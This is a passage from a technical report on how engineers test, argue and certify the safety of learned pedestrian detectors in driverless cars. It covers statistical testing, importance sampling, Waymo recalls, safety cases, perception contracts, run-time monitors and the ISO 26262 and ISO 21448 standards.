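However, the gain is partly due to how it was defined. An image counts only if it meets a listed condition, and 366 of the 1,000 images did. A random sample would therefore be expected to score at most about 37 per cent, however often the detector failed, while every image in the selected set met a listed condition automatically. The detector was also very small and missed 95.5 per cent of the pedestrians in the random sample, so almost any image with pedestrians would have exposed a failure.

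The selected 200 also included none of the three images with glare in the full set of 1,000, although the random sample included one. Glare alone scores 0.11, while the many images with small or distant pedestrians score at least 0.15 and so filled the places first. Only two of the 1,000 images showed night scenes. The method selected both, but two images are too few to test night driving. Hüger therefore requires engineers to report such gaps along with the results, and warns that the results are not unbiased estimates of performance.

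The detector also influenced its own test, because Hüger used its outputs to recognise small pedestrians, crowds and people near vehicles. If the detector missed everyone in an image, it could not mark the image as containing a small pedestrian, so the worst failures could receive a score of zero.

### Estimates for each situation

Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, keep a separate estimate for each situation, so that common situations cannot hide rare ones. They trained a much larger detector on a public collection of American driving images and counted how many of the people in 10,000 further images it found:

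| Situation | People in the images | Estimated share detected |
|---|---|---|
| All images | 24,650 | 65% |
| Clear, daytime | 4,242 | 65% |
| Rain, night | 375 | 58% |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 22 | 25% |

The detector's problem in fog is not visible in its overall score. It found only 5 of the 22 people in fog, but even missing all 22 would have lowered the score only from 65.32 to 65.30 per cent.

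For each situation, Herd and colleagues also calculate an *uncertainty*, which for *n* observations is 2/(*n* + 2). It is 0.0005 for clear days and 0.083 for fog at dawn or dusk. The collection contained only one truck in fog at night, and the detector missed it. The simple success rate is therefore zero, but the method estimates 33 per cent with an uncertainty of 0.67, which means that engineers know almost nothing about that situation.

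Twenty-two people are enough for a rough conclusion. If they count as independent trials, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true detection rate is about 8 to 45 per cent, so the detector almost certainly does worse in that fog than on a clear day. But several of the 22 may have appeared in the same image, in which case the interval should be wider.

This approach needs much more data. Engineers need 3,000 passes to support a failure rate below one in 1,000. To show this for each of 1,000 situations, they need 3 million passes, including 3,000 in the foggiest and least common situation. Herd and colleagues note that a realistic operational domain has dozens of conditions, so many situations would have hardly any data and the estimates would depend mainly on the prior.

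The method also assumes that the failure rate is constant within each situation. Herd and colleagues acknowledge that failures may cluster in ways the division into situations does not capture, such as among people in dark clothes at night. They add that a detector's performance can drift, while their calculation weights old and new observations equally. Above all, the overall estimate covers only the situations on the list. They call it "blind to scenarios that have never been encountered or conceived" and note that all scenario-based methods share this limit.

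A language model can add hazards to the list, as it did for Hüger, probably including some that a committee would forget, but nobody has a complete list to compare the longer list with.

### Simulation and rare-event sampling

A simulator can stage emergencies that are too rare or too dangerous to test in traffic, and repeat each one thousands of times with small changes. The usual way to estimate a real-world failure rate from these runs is *importance sampling*, which makes rare events common in the test and then corrects the estimate for their increased frequency.

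Suppose a child runs out between parked cars once in 100,000 trips, and the car hits the child in one out of 100 such cases. That is one collision in 10 million trips. Engineers simulating ordinary trips would need about 100 million to see ten collisions. If they put the child into every simulated trip, they would need only about 1,000. They would then multiply the simulated collision rate, 10/1,000, by 1/100,000, because the child runs out in only that fraction of real trips. The result is again one collision in 10 million trips.

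In general, let *p*(*x*) be the probability of situation *x* in real traffic and *q*(*x*) its probability in the simulator. After *n* runs, the estimated failure rate is

(1/*n*) × the sum of *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*) over all runs that ended in failure

The speedups vary widely. In *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018), O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues reported that their method was 2 to 20 times faster than ordinary random simulation of motorway driving. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues trained the simulated drivers around the car to make dangerous moves at critical moments, and reported that this made evaluation 1,000 to 100,000 times faster.

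These methods need fewer runs, but they depend on knowing which situations occur in real use and how often. If children really run out once in 20,000 trips, the estimate in the example is five times too low, and further runs will not correct it. A situation that never comes up in the simulator has a *q*(*x*) of zero and adds nothing to the estimate, however dangerous it is, so these methods, too, miss hazards that nobody listed.

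The simulated car must also fail when the real one would, so the simulator's images must cause the detector to make the same mistakes as real images do. In Kidd and Spivey's night trials, two of the three cars failed to slow for a mannequin with reflective strips. Engineers could have found this in a simulator only if someone had thought to add the strips and the simulated reflections had affected the network as real ones do.

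Engineers can compare the simulator with a test track, but the arithmetic of failure-free trials applies to that comparison too. The real failure rate is at most the simulated rate plus the rate at which the two disagree. If engineers stage 3,000 emergencies on both and get the same outcome every time, they can be 95 per cent confident that the two disagree in fewer than one emergency in 1,000. Even after a billion flawless simulated runs, they could therefore claim a failure rate no lower than about one in 1,000, and 3,000 flawless trials on the track would have shown that without a simulator. This is a worst case, since engineers may have good reasons to trust the simulator beyond the trials they compared, but a claim of a lower failure rate would then depend on those reasons rather than on the number of runs.

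Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* that developers lack sound rules for deciding when to stop testing and how much risk remains. They propose models based on the probability of failure per scenario, which depends on how the scenarios are drawn. If a car passes 3,000 scenarios drawn from a catalogue, engineers can conclude that it fails in fewer than one in 1,000 scenarios drawn the same way. To convert this into failures per mile, they must know how often each scenario occurs on the road. Zhao and colleagues also find that neither scenario testing nor ordinary driving is always better. Scenario tests can find faults sooner, but they can also concentrate on the wrong faults.

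### Waymo and stopped school buses

Waymo's system had driven 100 million miles by July 2025 and was adding about 2 million a week, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). On 22 September, one of its cars stopped for a school bus in Atlanta, then drove round the front of the bus and past its extended stop arm while students were getting off. NHTSA learned of this from a media report and opened an investigation in October. The agency thought it very likely that similar incidents had already happened.

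School buses are a common hazard, and Waymo attributes the behaviour to a change in its own software. In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), submitted to NHTSA, Waymo explains that its cars already had a feature to keep them from obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the system predicts what other road users will do. After that, the software sometimes classified a Waymo car waiting for a school bus as being in the bus's way, and the car drove on. On this account, the fault came from combining an old feature with a new prediction method, so driving more miles with earlier releases could not have revealed it.

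Waymo's engineers identified the behaviour in October and wrote a correction. After what the company calls successful validation, they installed it on all affected cars between 5 and 17 November. Waymo filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles on 10 December. It knew of 12 traffic citations related to the fault and no collisions.

*Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani, 2026) reports that Waymo tested its software with the Austin school district's own buses in December, but another of its cars passed a stopped bus there on 12 January, and the district's count of incidents reached 24.

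NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of the January incident. On a clear, dry morning, the empty Waymo approached the bus from the opposite direction and was the first vehicle to stop for it. It then sent a question to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human-driven cars also passed the bus.

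On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a *recall query* covering 2,895 vehicles to find out whether the correction worked. NHTSA will also look for the causes of the incidents after 17 November 2025, which make up most of those it had identified, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) quotes Waymo's response that it had made "significant improvements to vehicle behavior around school buses" and had received no citations since March. That is encouraging, but weaker evidence than eight months without an incident would be, because school buses mostly stop running during the summer holidays and a car can pass a bus without getting a citation. The first event that Waymo traced to the original fault did not lead to one. Estimating a failure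 rate would also require knowing how many stopped buses the cars encountered after March.

Nobody has established why the later incidents happened or whether learned perception contributed to them. According to Waymo, the original fault was in prediction and decision-making, after the car had already recognised the bus. In January, a person answered the car's question incorrectly, although the question suggests that the car had not determined on its own whether the signals were active. The later incidents may have several causes, and a test confirming that one has been fixed may not detect the others.

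### Closed motorway lanes

In June 2026 Waymo recalled nearly 3,900 cars because some had entered motorway construction zones. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* describes incidents in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area in April and May, in which cars drove past ramp-closure signs. NHTSA warned that a car might continue at speed inside the closed zone. Such a failure can begin in perception, if the network misses the signs or cones, or later, if the car detects them but does not infer that the lane is closed.

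Roadworks are common, but their layouts vary so much that a fleet can pass many of them and still meet a new layout. The problem persisted in November, when Waymo stopped driving on motorways throughout the United States after a ban in California, as Aguilar Prieto (2026) reports in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*. It had been using motorways in five of its 13 operating areas. Hale (2026), in *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*, reports that a further recall covered 4,488 cars after cars entered closed lanes 11 times, and that Waymo still had no final fix at the end of the month.

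Waymo had also restricted motorway driving after the June recall, while it worked on a correction. It took a similar step earlier in the year, when NHTSA reported that its cars might slow down and then drive into standing water on faster roads. By 20 April Waymo had tightened its weather limits and updated its maps. Both measures narrow the gap between tests and real use by removing from real use the situations that the cars handle badly. This works if the company can tell in advance where or when they will occur, as it can with motorways and, to some extent, floods. A stopped school bus can appear on almost any street, but only at certain hours. In 2025 NHTSA had asked Waymo whether it would stop driving at those hours, as the Austin school district had requested.

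## Proving the system around an unproved component

Tests cannot prove that the pedestrian detector is correct, but engineers can reduce what the tests have to show. The proof that the braking car stops in time assumed only that the detector reports the pedestrian at the right distance. If engineers can establish the rest by calculation and measuring the brakes, the detector's tests need to support only that assumption, not the safety of the whole car.

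### Deductive steps and tested claims

Engineers usually set out such reasoning in a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. The argument is a tree with a claim at the top, such as "the car causes fewer than one crash in 100 million miles". This claim is supported by claims about the brakes, the braking program and the detector, which divide into narrower claims, and the lowest claims rest directly on evidence such as test results. According to *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021), John Rushby suggested in 2015 that every step from lower claims to a higher one should be deductive, so that only the lowest claims depend on induction.

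*Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) developed this idea into a general method. Bloomfield and Rushby want the steps in a safety case's argument to be "as deductive as possible and inductive only as strictly necessary". Suppose a safety case claims that the car brakes for adults, for children and for cyclists, and concludes that it brakes for everyone on the road. This follows only if there are no other groups on the road. Under Assurance 2.0, the engineers have to state that assumption as a *side claim* and support it with its own evidence. A reader may then notice that wheelchair users are missing.

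The best argument for requiring deductive steps is that an inductive step can hide a doubt between the claims, where no reviewer is likely to look for it. Deductive steps also make it easier for software to check an argument, which is the aim of *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024).

The lowest claims need a different kind of scrutiny. Bloomfield and Rushby ask how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true, and how likely if it were false. One measure they describe divides the difference between the two probabilities by their sum, so it is near 0 for weak evidence and near 1 for strong. For example, a good detector might miss one pedestrian in 100,000 and a bad one might miss one in 1,000. The good detector will almost certainly pass 100 trials, but the bad one also has a 90 per cent chance of passing them, so the measure is only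 0.05. After 3,000 passes, the measure is 0.9.

A good argument against the requirement is that adding a side claim makes a step valid without making the conclusion more certain, since "there are no other groups" is itself an inductive claim. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that some steps will stay inductive and want engineers to mark the gap with a claim that visibly lacks support.

The method can also be too strict. Engineers using it search for *defeaters*, reasons the argument might fail. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), which applies Assurance 2.0 to the most advanced AI models, explains that the top claim counts as unsupported until the engineers have either refuted every defeater or accepted it as a residual doubt. Until then, an open question about a minor sensor has the same effect as an open question about the brakes. *A Subjective Logic-based method for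 runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) contrasts such all-or-nothing defeaters with methods that express confidence as a number.

But numerical levels of confidence are hard to combine. If every step is deductive and the claims are independent, confidence in the top claim is the product of the confidence in the lowest ones. Twenty claims at 99 per cent each give 82 per cent. If the claims are not independent, total doubt may reach 20 per cent. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a review by Graydon and Holloway, which found that 12 more elaborate ways of calculating confidence could all give implausible results.

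The requirement seems worthwhile for a car with a learned detector because it shows exactly which claims the tests have to support, although it doesn't make the tests any stronger.

### From misperceptions to crashes

Safety cases for driverless cars often don't show how a detector's performance affects the safety of the car. Salay and colleagues point to an earlier template with two sample claims, one that the car has at most 89 crashes per million miles and another that a detector correctly identifies traffic lights in 87 per cent of the images containing them. The template did not show how the second figure affects the first.

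Their own template supplies that step. Engineers begin with the hazard analysis of the car and pick out the situations in which a perception error could cause a crash, such as a pedestrian stepping into the road. For each situation, they work out which *pattern* of errors is dangerous. Missing a pedestrian in one image may be harmless, while missing the same pedestrian for a whole second may not be. They then multiply three rates to bound the crashes from that situation:

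how often the situation occurs × how often the dangerous pattern occurs in it × how often the pattern then leads to a crash

The bound for the whole car is the sum of these products plus an allowance for unforeseen crashes. Every step is arithmetic, so the total is right if the individual bounds are right.

Here is a simplified version with invented numbers. The car may cause at most one crash in 100 million miles (10<sup>−8</sup> per mile). A pedestrian steps out in front of it once in 10,000 miles, and half of all misses lead to a crash, because in the other half the pedestrian jumps back or the driver brakes. If the detector misses a share *m* of these pedestrians, the crash rate per mile is

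1/10,000 × *m* × 1/2

The crash rate stays within the target if the miss rate *m* is at most 2 in 10,000 encounters. By the rule of three, supporting that claim with 95 per cent confidence takes about 15,000 encounters without a miss. Showing directly that the crash rate meets the target would take 300 million miles without a crash.

Most of the large reduction in test mileage comes from staging encounters with pedestrians, not from the argument. In ordinary traffic, a car would have to drive 150 million miles to meet 15,000 pedestrians. The argument alone therefore halves the distance, by letting engineers count every missed detection and not just those that end in a crash. The rest of the reduction depends on the staged pedestrians being as hard to detect as real ones.

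The other two rates need evidence too, because an error in either one changes the crash rate in proportion.

A real car also faces more than one hazard. Suppose there are ten, each as frequent and as dangerous as the first, and the engineers give each a tenth of the permitted crashes. The detector may then miss only 2 in 100,000 in each situation, and showing this takes 150,000 encounters per situation, or 1.5 million in all. That is still too few for 95 per cent confidence in the total, because each of the ten separate bounds has up to a 5 per cent chance of being wrong. If the engineers instead staged a random mixture of the ten situations, in the proportions found on the road, they would need only 150,000 encounters in all. But they would have to know those proportions, and they would learn less about each situation.

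### A stopped car ahead

Salay and colleagues used real data to analyze one hazard, in which a car driving at up to 40 km/h approaches a stopped car. A neural network detects vehicles from *lidar*, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses and here scans the scene ten times a second. By calculation and simulation, they found that interrupting braking for 0.48 seconds, or about five scans, causes a crash if it happens at the worst moment. The car's software continues to treat a vehicle as present until the network has missed it nine times in a row. A crash therefore requires the network to miss the stopped car in at least 14 of the at most 55 scans during the approach.

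They tested the network on 1,546 scans from a public collection:

| Scene | Scans | Missed the car ahead | Upper bound on miss rate (99% confidence) | Resulting bound on 14 misses in 55 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1,479 | 5.2% | 6.7% | 1 in 87,000 |
| Crowded | 67 | 4.5% | 11.0% | 1 in 490 |

When the two kinds of scene are weighted by how common they are, the chance of a dangerous pattern is at most about 1 in 10,000 approaches. Crowded scenes account for almost 90 per cent of this bound, although the network did slightly better in them. The bound is high because there were only 67 scans of crowded scenes, so the engineers know to collect more of these next.

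Salay and colleagues assume that there is a junction every 500 metres, that a stopped car may be waiting at each one, and that every dangerous pattern ends in a crash. Under these assumptions, they derive a bound of 2.2 × 10<sup>−7</sup> crashes per scan. At 36,000 scans an hour, that is one crash in about 5,000 kilometres (3,100 miles). Human drivers in the cities that IIHS studied had one police-reportable crash of any kind in about 250,000 miles. The assumptions are cautious, so the real car would probably do much better than the bound, but the argument does not prove that it would.

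The calculation is too optimistic in another respect, because it treats the misses as independent. Salay and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption fails for unusual cars, which the network is likely to keep missing once it has missed them. Suppose the network never recognises one stopped car in 1,000 because of its shape. The dangerous pattern then occurs at least once in 1,000 approaches, ten times the calculated bound. In the test data, such cars would raise the miss rate by only about 0.1 percentage points, too little to notice beside a rate of 5 per cent.

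They also left open how much to allow for unforeseen crashes. For a full safety case, they suggest starting from a list of pre-crash scenarios that covers 99.4 per cent of reported light-vehicle crashes. But that list describes how human drivers crash, and a driverless car may crash in ways that people rarely do, such as by braking hard for a shadow.

The template is practical when engineers retrain the network, because only the lowest claims, about misses in single scans, depend directly on the particular network. Engineers can test the new version, put its miss rates into the same formulas and leave the rest of the argument unchanged.

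### Contracts on perception

A *perception contract* sets limits on the detector's errors, and engineers then prove that the car is safe as long as the detector stays within them. This differs from the template, which multiplies probabilities.

The proof about the braking car assumed that the network reports the right distance, but a much weaker assumption is enough. At 15 metres per second the car needs 26.25 metres to stop, and the program brakes for any pedestrian reported less than 60 metres ahead. The car therefore stops in time if the network reports someone in its path, at any distance under 60 metres, before the pedestrian is 26.25 metres away. Even if the network reported a pedestrian 27 metres away as being 55 metres away, the car would still stop in time. To rule out ghost braking, the contract needs a second clause requiring the network to report nobody within 60 metres when the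 road is clear.

Mitra, Păsăreanu and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Verification Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems*, explain that a perception contract relates the true state of the world to the network's estimate of it. Because the contract does not refer to pixels, engineers do not have to define a pedestrian in an image, but a neural network verifier also cannot prove that the network satisfies the contract. Engineers have to test that by comparing the network's estimates with the true distance, which they measure on a track or read from a simulator.

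Researchers have used such contracts for lane keeping, formation flight and automated landing. They can also use the contracts to find the conditions in which a system is safe. They begin with a wide range of conditions and check whether the network's errors stay within limits that guarantee safety. If not, they narrow the range and check again. For automated landing, this produced ranges of ambient light and sun angle. Mitra and colleagues caution that such results hold only within a narrow operational domain, because the contracts are based on a fixed set of data.

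### An aircraft that taxis by camera

Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, calculated a contract automatically. They studied an experimental system that steers an aircraft along a taxiway. A network called TaxiNet estimates the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its heading from a camera image. A conventional controller then steers the aircraft left, right or straight ahead. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the centre line and within 35 degrees of the line's direction.

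The analysis left out the network and assumed it could output anything. A program then worked backwards from every way the aircraft could break the two rules to find which sequences of outputs would prevent this. The result is the *weakest* assumption that guarantees safety, meaning it forbids nothing unnecessarily.

In the simplest version, the aircraft can be left of centre, near the centre or right of centre, and can point left, straight ahead or right, which gives nine possible outputs. If the aircraft is on the right and pointing right, three outputs are acceptable. One of them wrongly places the aircraft near the centre, still pointing right, but this error is harmless because all three outputs make the controller steer left.

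The assumption has 7 states, compared with 99 for the model of the controller and the aircraft. With a much finer division into 303 possible outputs, the assumption has 301 states, compared with 92,709 for the model. That calculation took 82 seconds on a laptop. The size of the network makes no difference because the analysis doesn't use the network's internals.

Păsăreanu and colleagues also used the assumption as a *run-time monitor*, a program that checks the network's outputs during operation and stops the system if they violate the assumption. A second program confirmed that, in the model, the aircraft with this monitor never breaks either safety rule. The monitor does not need the aircraft's true position, which is unavailable on a real taxiway, because in this simplified model the starting position and the commands given since then fully determine where the aircraft is. A real aircraft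 drifts with the wind and its tyres slip, so the position calculated by the monitor would slowly become wrong.

The monitor also intervenes often. Păsăreanu and colleagues estimated the network's error rates from 11,108 images. In one set of estimates, the network classified an aircraft left of centre as near the centre 68 per cent of the time. The probability that the monitor stops the aircraft approaches 1 as it taxis for longer, though more slowly with a more accurate version of the network. Stopping on a taxiway is inconvenient but usually safe, whereas a car that stops without warning on a motorway is a hazard.

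### Proofs with measured error rates

A contract with fixed limits fails the first time the network exceeds them. Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, allow for occasional errors of any size. They measure how often the network makes each possible estimate in each situation, and put a confidence interval around every rate. A program then calculates the lowest probability of success for any rates within those intervals. If the system moves to a new environment, they collect new data and calculate the probability that the new error rates lie within the old intervals.

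In their first example, a simulated agent has to reach a target within 100 steps without hitting a barrier, using noisy estimates of the target's position. For ten starting points, they proved minimum success probabilities of between 69 and 84 per cent. In the four test sets from an unchanged environment, the agent succeeded every time. The proved figures are lower partly because they come from a worst-case calculation over a coarse grid. In a separate comparison, halving the width of the grid squares raised the proved probability from 4 per cent to 99.98 per cent.

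Their second example is a small car in a computer game that must climb a hill, with a network estimating its position from noisy pictures. They proved a success probability of 99.91 per cent for two starting states. This was not a hard test, because in both states the car is already near the top and moving at or close to full speed.

The check on new environments worked well for large changes. The probability that the old model still applied was 65 to 78 per cent in the unchanged environment and zero in all ten changed ones. In those ten, the agent's success rate had fallen to between 2.5 and 50.5 per cent. Peper and colleagues left out smaller changes because they could not establish whether those environments lay outside the model. Each probability is a median over all the grid squares, so the model may fit less well in up to half of them.

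They name scale as the main limitation. The game has only two quantities to track, position and speed, yet its model needs about 23,000 transitions between states. A street with several pedestrians has far more quantities to track.

### Monitors that run in the car

The taxiing monitor could track the aircraft because the aircraft's commands determined its position. A monitor for a car has to recognise danger in some other way, because the car's commands do not determine where pedestrians are.

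*Connected Dependability Cage* (Aslam, Habib and colleagues, 2026) describes two approaches tried on a Volkswagen ID.3. One uses a monitor that compares the outputs of a camera network and a lidar network. The monitor considers only objects in a *safe zone* around the car, because disagreements about distant objects are common and mostly harmless. The size of the zone depends on the car's speed, steering angle and braking distance. In the test, the car approached a box with a picture of a car on it. The camera network reported a truck and the lidar network reported no vehicle, so the monitor triggered an emergency stop.

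The monitor can detect that the two networks disagree, but not which one is right. Stopping was reasonable in that case because there was a box in the road, but the same disagreement over a picture on a roadside billboard could cause ghost braking. If both networks miss a pedestrian, the monitor does nothing because they agree.

The second monitor is itself a neural network that detects scenes unlike its training images. It raised an alarm for a person lying in the road, and the car stopped. The researchers then retrained the car's perception network on the recorded scene. When they repeated the test, the perception network recognised the person as a pedestrian and the monitor no longer raised an alarm, so it was left to the ordinary driving system to avoid the person.

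These were demonstrations in a car park, without measured rates of missed dangers or false alarms. Aslam and colleagues also propose switching to a simpler perception system without machine learning when something unfamiliar appears, but have not yet tested the switch.

Measuring a monitor's reliability takes as much testing as the monitor was supposed to save. Suppose the detector misses 2 pedestrians in 1,000, ten times the invented target above. A monitor that catches nine out of ten misses would bring the rate down to 2 in 10,000. To support that claim with 95 per cent confidence, it must catch about 30 misses in a row. But the detector takes 15,000 encounters to produce 30 misses, and testing the detector and monitor together would have taken the same number of encounters. Engineers could create artificial misses by deleting some of the detector's outputs, but the monitor might catch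 those and still fail on real ones, because whatever made the detector miss a pedestrian may also make the monitor miss that pedestrian.

### Sensors that fail together

Redundant sensors seem to greatly reduce the testing needed. Suppose the car has a camera and a lidar, each with its own network, and brakes if either reports a pedestrian. If each misses 1 pedestrian in 100 and the misses are independent, both miss the same pedestrian only once in 10,000 encounters. Engineers could support each figure of 1 in 100 with about 300 encounters, then multiply the two to get the combined rate.

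Butler and Finelli examined this reasoning for conventional software. Suppose three teams each write a version of a program, and the system uses the majority answer. If each version fails on one input in a million, independently of the others, two or more fail together on about 3 inputs in a trillion. At one input a second, the system has about a 1 in 100 million chance of failing within an hour. If the failures aren't independent, that chance could be anything from zero to about 1 in 100.

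Engineers can often justify assuming that hardware faults are independent, because they can put the computers in separate housings, with separate power supplies and electrical isolation. They cannot isolate programmers' mistakes from one another in this way. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. On average, each version failed on only 7 inputs in 10,000, but versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

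Such experiments can refute independence but cannot establish it for very reliable systems. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and two fail together once in 10 million hours. If the versions failed independently, joint failures would be about a thousand times rarer. But testers who ran the system for 100 years would probably see no joint failure, and might wrongly conclude that the versions were independent.

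The camera and the lidar are more plausibly independent than three programs, because they use different physics. Darkness blinds a camera but not a lidar, which provides its own light. Still, heavy fog can affect both, and their networks may have learned from recordings of the same streets. If one pedestrian in 1,000 is lying down and neither network has learned to recognise such people, both will miss at least one pedestrian in 1,000, ten times the calculated rate. A test of 300 ordinary encounters has a 74 per cent chance of including nobody lying down. Engineers have to test the sensors together to find out how often both fail at once, and supporting a joint failure rate of 2 in 10,000 again takes 15,000 encounters.

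Adding a second sensor also involves a tradeoff between missed pedestrians and false alarms. A car that brakes when either sensor reports a pedestrian will also brake for either sensor's false alarms. If it brakes only when both agree, it has fewer false alarms but misses nearly 2 pedestrians in 100. A second sensor can still make the car much safer, but engineers cannot calculate how much safer by testing each sensor separately.

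### Networks that map images to steering

So far, the car has had a perception component whose output engineers can compare with the street. An *end-to-end* network takes in camera images and directly outputs steering and braking commands. It does not output a distance, so engineers cannot write a contract about distance errors. If the car hits a pedestrian, they also cannot easily tell whether the network failed to detect the person or detected them and responded badly.

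The part of the crash calculation that concerns how often hazards occur is still usable. If a pedestrian steps out once every 10,000 miles and the limit is one crash per 100 million miles, the car may crash in at most 1 in 10,000 encounters. Supporting that rate takes about 30,000 encounters without a crash, which would mean 300 million miles of ordinary driving. All of the saving in miles now comes from staging the encounters instead of waiting for them to happen on the road.

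Testing an end-to-end network also takes more work per encounter. Engineers can test a detector on stored images, but the network's steering commands change what the camera records next, so they have to test it on a track or in a simulator that responds to those commands. They also can't use a formula for stopping distance to extend results from one speed to another, because the network controls when and how hard the car brakes. If they retrain the network, they have to repeat the tests of the whole car's behaviour, not just its perception.

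Researchers have tried to prove such systems safe by adding a mathematical model of what the camera sees. Mitra and colleagues describe a method for aircraft landing that represents the camera and runway as a second neural network, joins it to the network that flies the aircraft, and verifies the two together. The combined network takes the aircraft's position as input instead of an image, so engineers can state the safe region in metres. But each runway needs its own model. Another method builds a road scene from triangles and works out which camera positions would produce identical images. This took about an hour for the largest scenes, which had up to 800 triangle edges. A third method uses a network to generate the images and has the same limitation as in the verification competition.

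Proofs are easier when the input is small. Mitra and colleagues report that the tool Verisig proved safety for simulated racing cars in which one network maps lidar measurements directly to control commands. Nobody had scaled the tool to the kind of network that usually processes camera images.

Engineers can also put a separate safety system around the end-to-end network that overrules dangerous commands. Aslam and colleagues mention that earlier versions of their comparison monitor supervised whole driving systems, for example by checking that the safe zone was free of obstacles. The automatic braking system could also do this. The proof would then be about the braking system and would hold for any command from the network, and the contract would apply to the braking system's own detector.

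That detector does not have to use machine learning. Aslam and colleagues propose a simpler perception system that uses fixed rules to group nearby lidar points and fit shapes to them, with rectangles for vehicles and cylinders for pedestrians. An engineer can read these rules, but only tests can show how often they find a real person. They may miss someone lying in the road, who does not look much like an upright cylinder.

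The safety system would also have to control the steering. At 15 metres per second, the car needs 26.25 metres to stop, so braking alone cannot prevent a collision if the network makes it swerve towards someone standing at the roadside 10 metres ahead. The safety system has to block the swerve before it begins, which means its detector must find people beside the car's path as reliably as people in it.

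## What standards and regulators accept in place of proof

Before a carmaker sells a car with a learned pedestrian detector, its engineers have to persuade assessors and regulators that the car is safe enough. ISO 26262, the main safety standard for car electronics and software, assumes that programmers write the software from a specification. Newer standards don't assume this and instead require a documented safety argument based on test evidence.

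### ISO 26262 and its software methods

ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctioning electronics or software. Engineers rate each hazard by how severe the injuries could be, how often the driving situation occurs and how easily a driver could keep control. Together, these ratings give an *automotive safety integrity level* from A to D, or no level if ordinary quality management is enough. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the table of combinations. A life-threatening hazard in a very common situation gets a B if drivers can easily control it and a D if they hardly can. If missing a pedestrian and ghost braking (braking for an obstacle that isn't there) are both life-threatening and arise in very common situations, missing a pedestrian gets a B, because the driver can still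 brake, and ghost braking gets a D, because the driver can hardly control it.

The safety level assigned to software determines how strictly engineers must develop it, but doesn't limit how often it may fail. Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, describe the underlying principle that sufficiently rigorous development makes the remaining risk acceptable. The evidence for this is largely experience with earlier software, so even conventional code is approved partly by induction.

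Many of the required methods do not apply to a neural network. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, reviewed the 75 techniques in the standard's software part. Of these, 34 apply to individual components, and about 40 per cent of those have no counterpart for a learned component. For example, a rule against reusing variable names cannot be applied to a list of weights. Other techniques carry over unchanged, such as testing values at the edge of the permitted range and fault injection, in which engineers can break connections in a network and observe the effect.

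In the 2018 report, Salay and Czarnecki looked at 83 methods and calculated how many would remain if a component lacked either a specification or an implementation that people can read. They gave double weight to the methods that the standard highly recommends:

| Component | Verification methods that remain | Testing methods that remain |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, readable implementation | 50% | 52% |
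| Specification, unreadable implementation | 26% | 97% |

A pedestrian detector has neither, and the table doesn't cover that case. Any method that works when both are missing must also work when only one is, so at most 26 per cent of the verification methods and 52 per cent of the testing methods remain usable. These percentages count methods and don't measure how much each one contributes to safety.

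Salay and colleagues recommended that ISO 26262 require partial specifications instead of complete ones where perception is involved. One example is the rule that a pedestrian must be less than 9 feet (2.7 metres) tall. This rule can filter out some false detections, but it cannot find a pedestrian the network has missed. They also advised against end-to-end networks, because the standard relies on dividing a system into parts that an assessor can understand.

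### Hazards without a malfunction

A detector that misses a pedestrian may be working as its engineers built it. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards like this, which come from the limits of sensors and algorithms or from foreseeable misuse. Engineers test the car in the dangerous scenarios they know about, search for others, and estimate how likely the car is to meet one they haven't found. They also choose an *acceptance criterion* for the remaining risk, such as being no more dangerous than a competent human driver. They use this criterion to set *validation targets*, which are measurable results the car must achieve in simulation, on a track or on the road.

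Abbaspour and colleagues at the chipmaker Qualcomm illustrate this with a feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways. If the car wrongly places itself on a motorway when it is on a similar road nearby, it may offer the feature where it cannot steer safely. This hazard gets no safety level under ISO 26262, partly because the driver remains responsible, but engineers still have to assess it under ISO 21448 because it could injure someone.

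In the example, the target is at most one undesired event, such as a collision, per million kilometres, and the perception component may wrongly classify the road once in ten hours. At 100 km/h, ten hours is 1,000 kilometres, so the two figures are consistent only if no more than one wrong classification in 1,000 leads to an undesired event. The example is a proof of concept and includes no data on that ratio. A carmaker would have to measure it, and would need to drive about 3 million kilometres without an undesired event to confirm the overall target directly.

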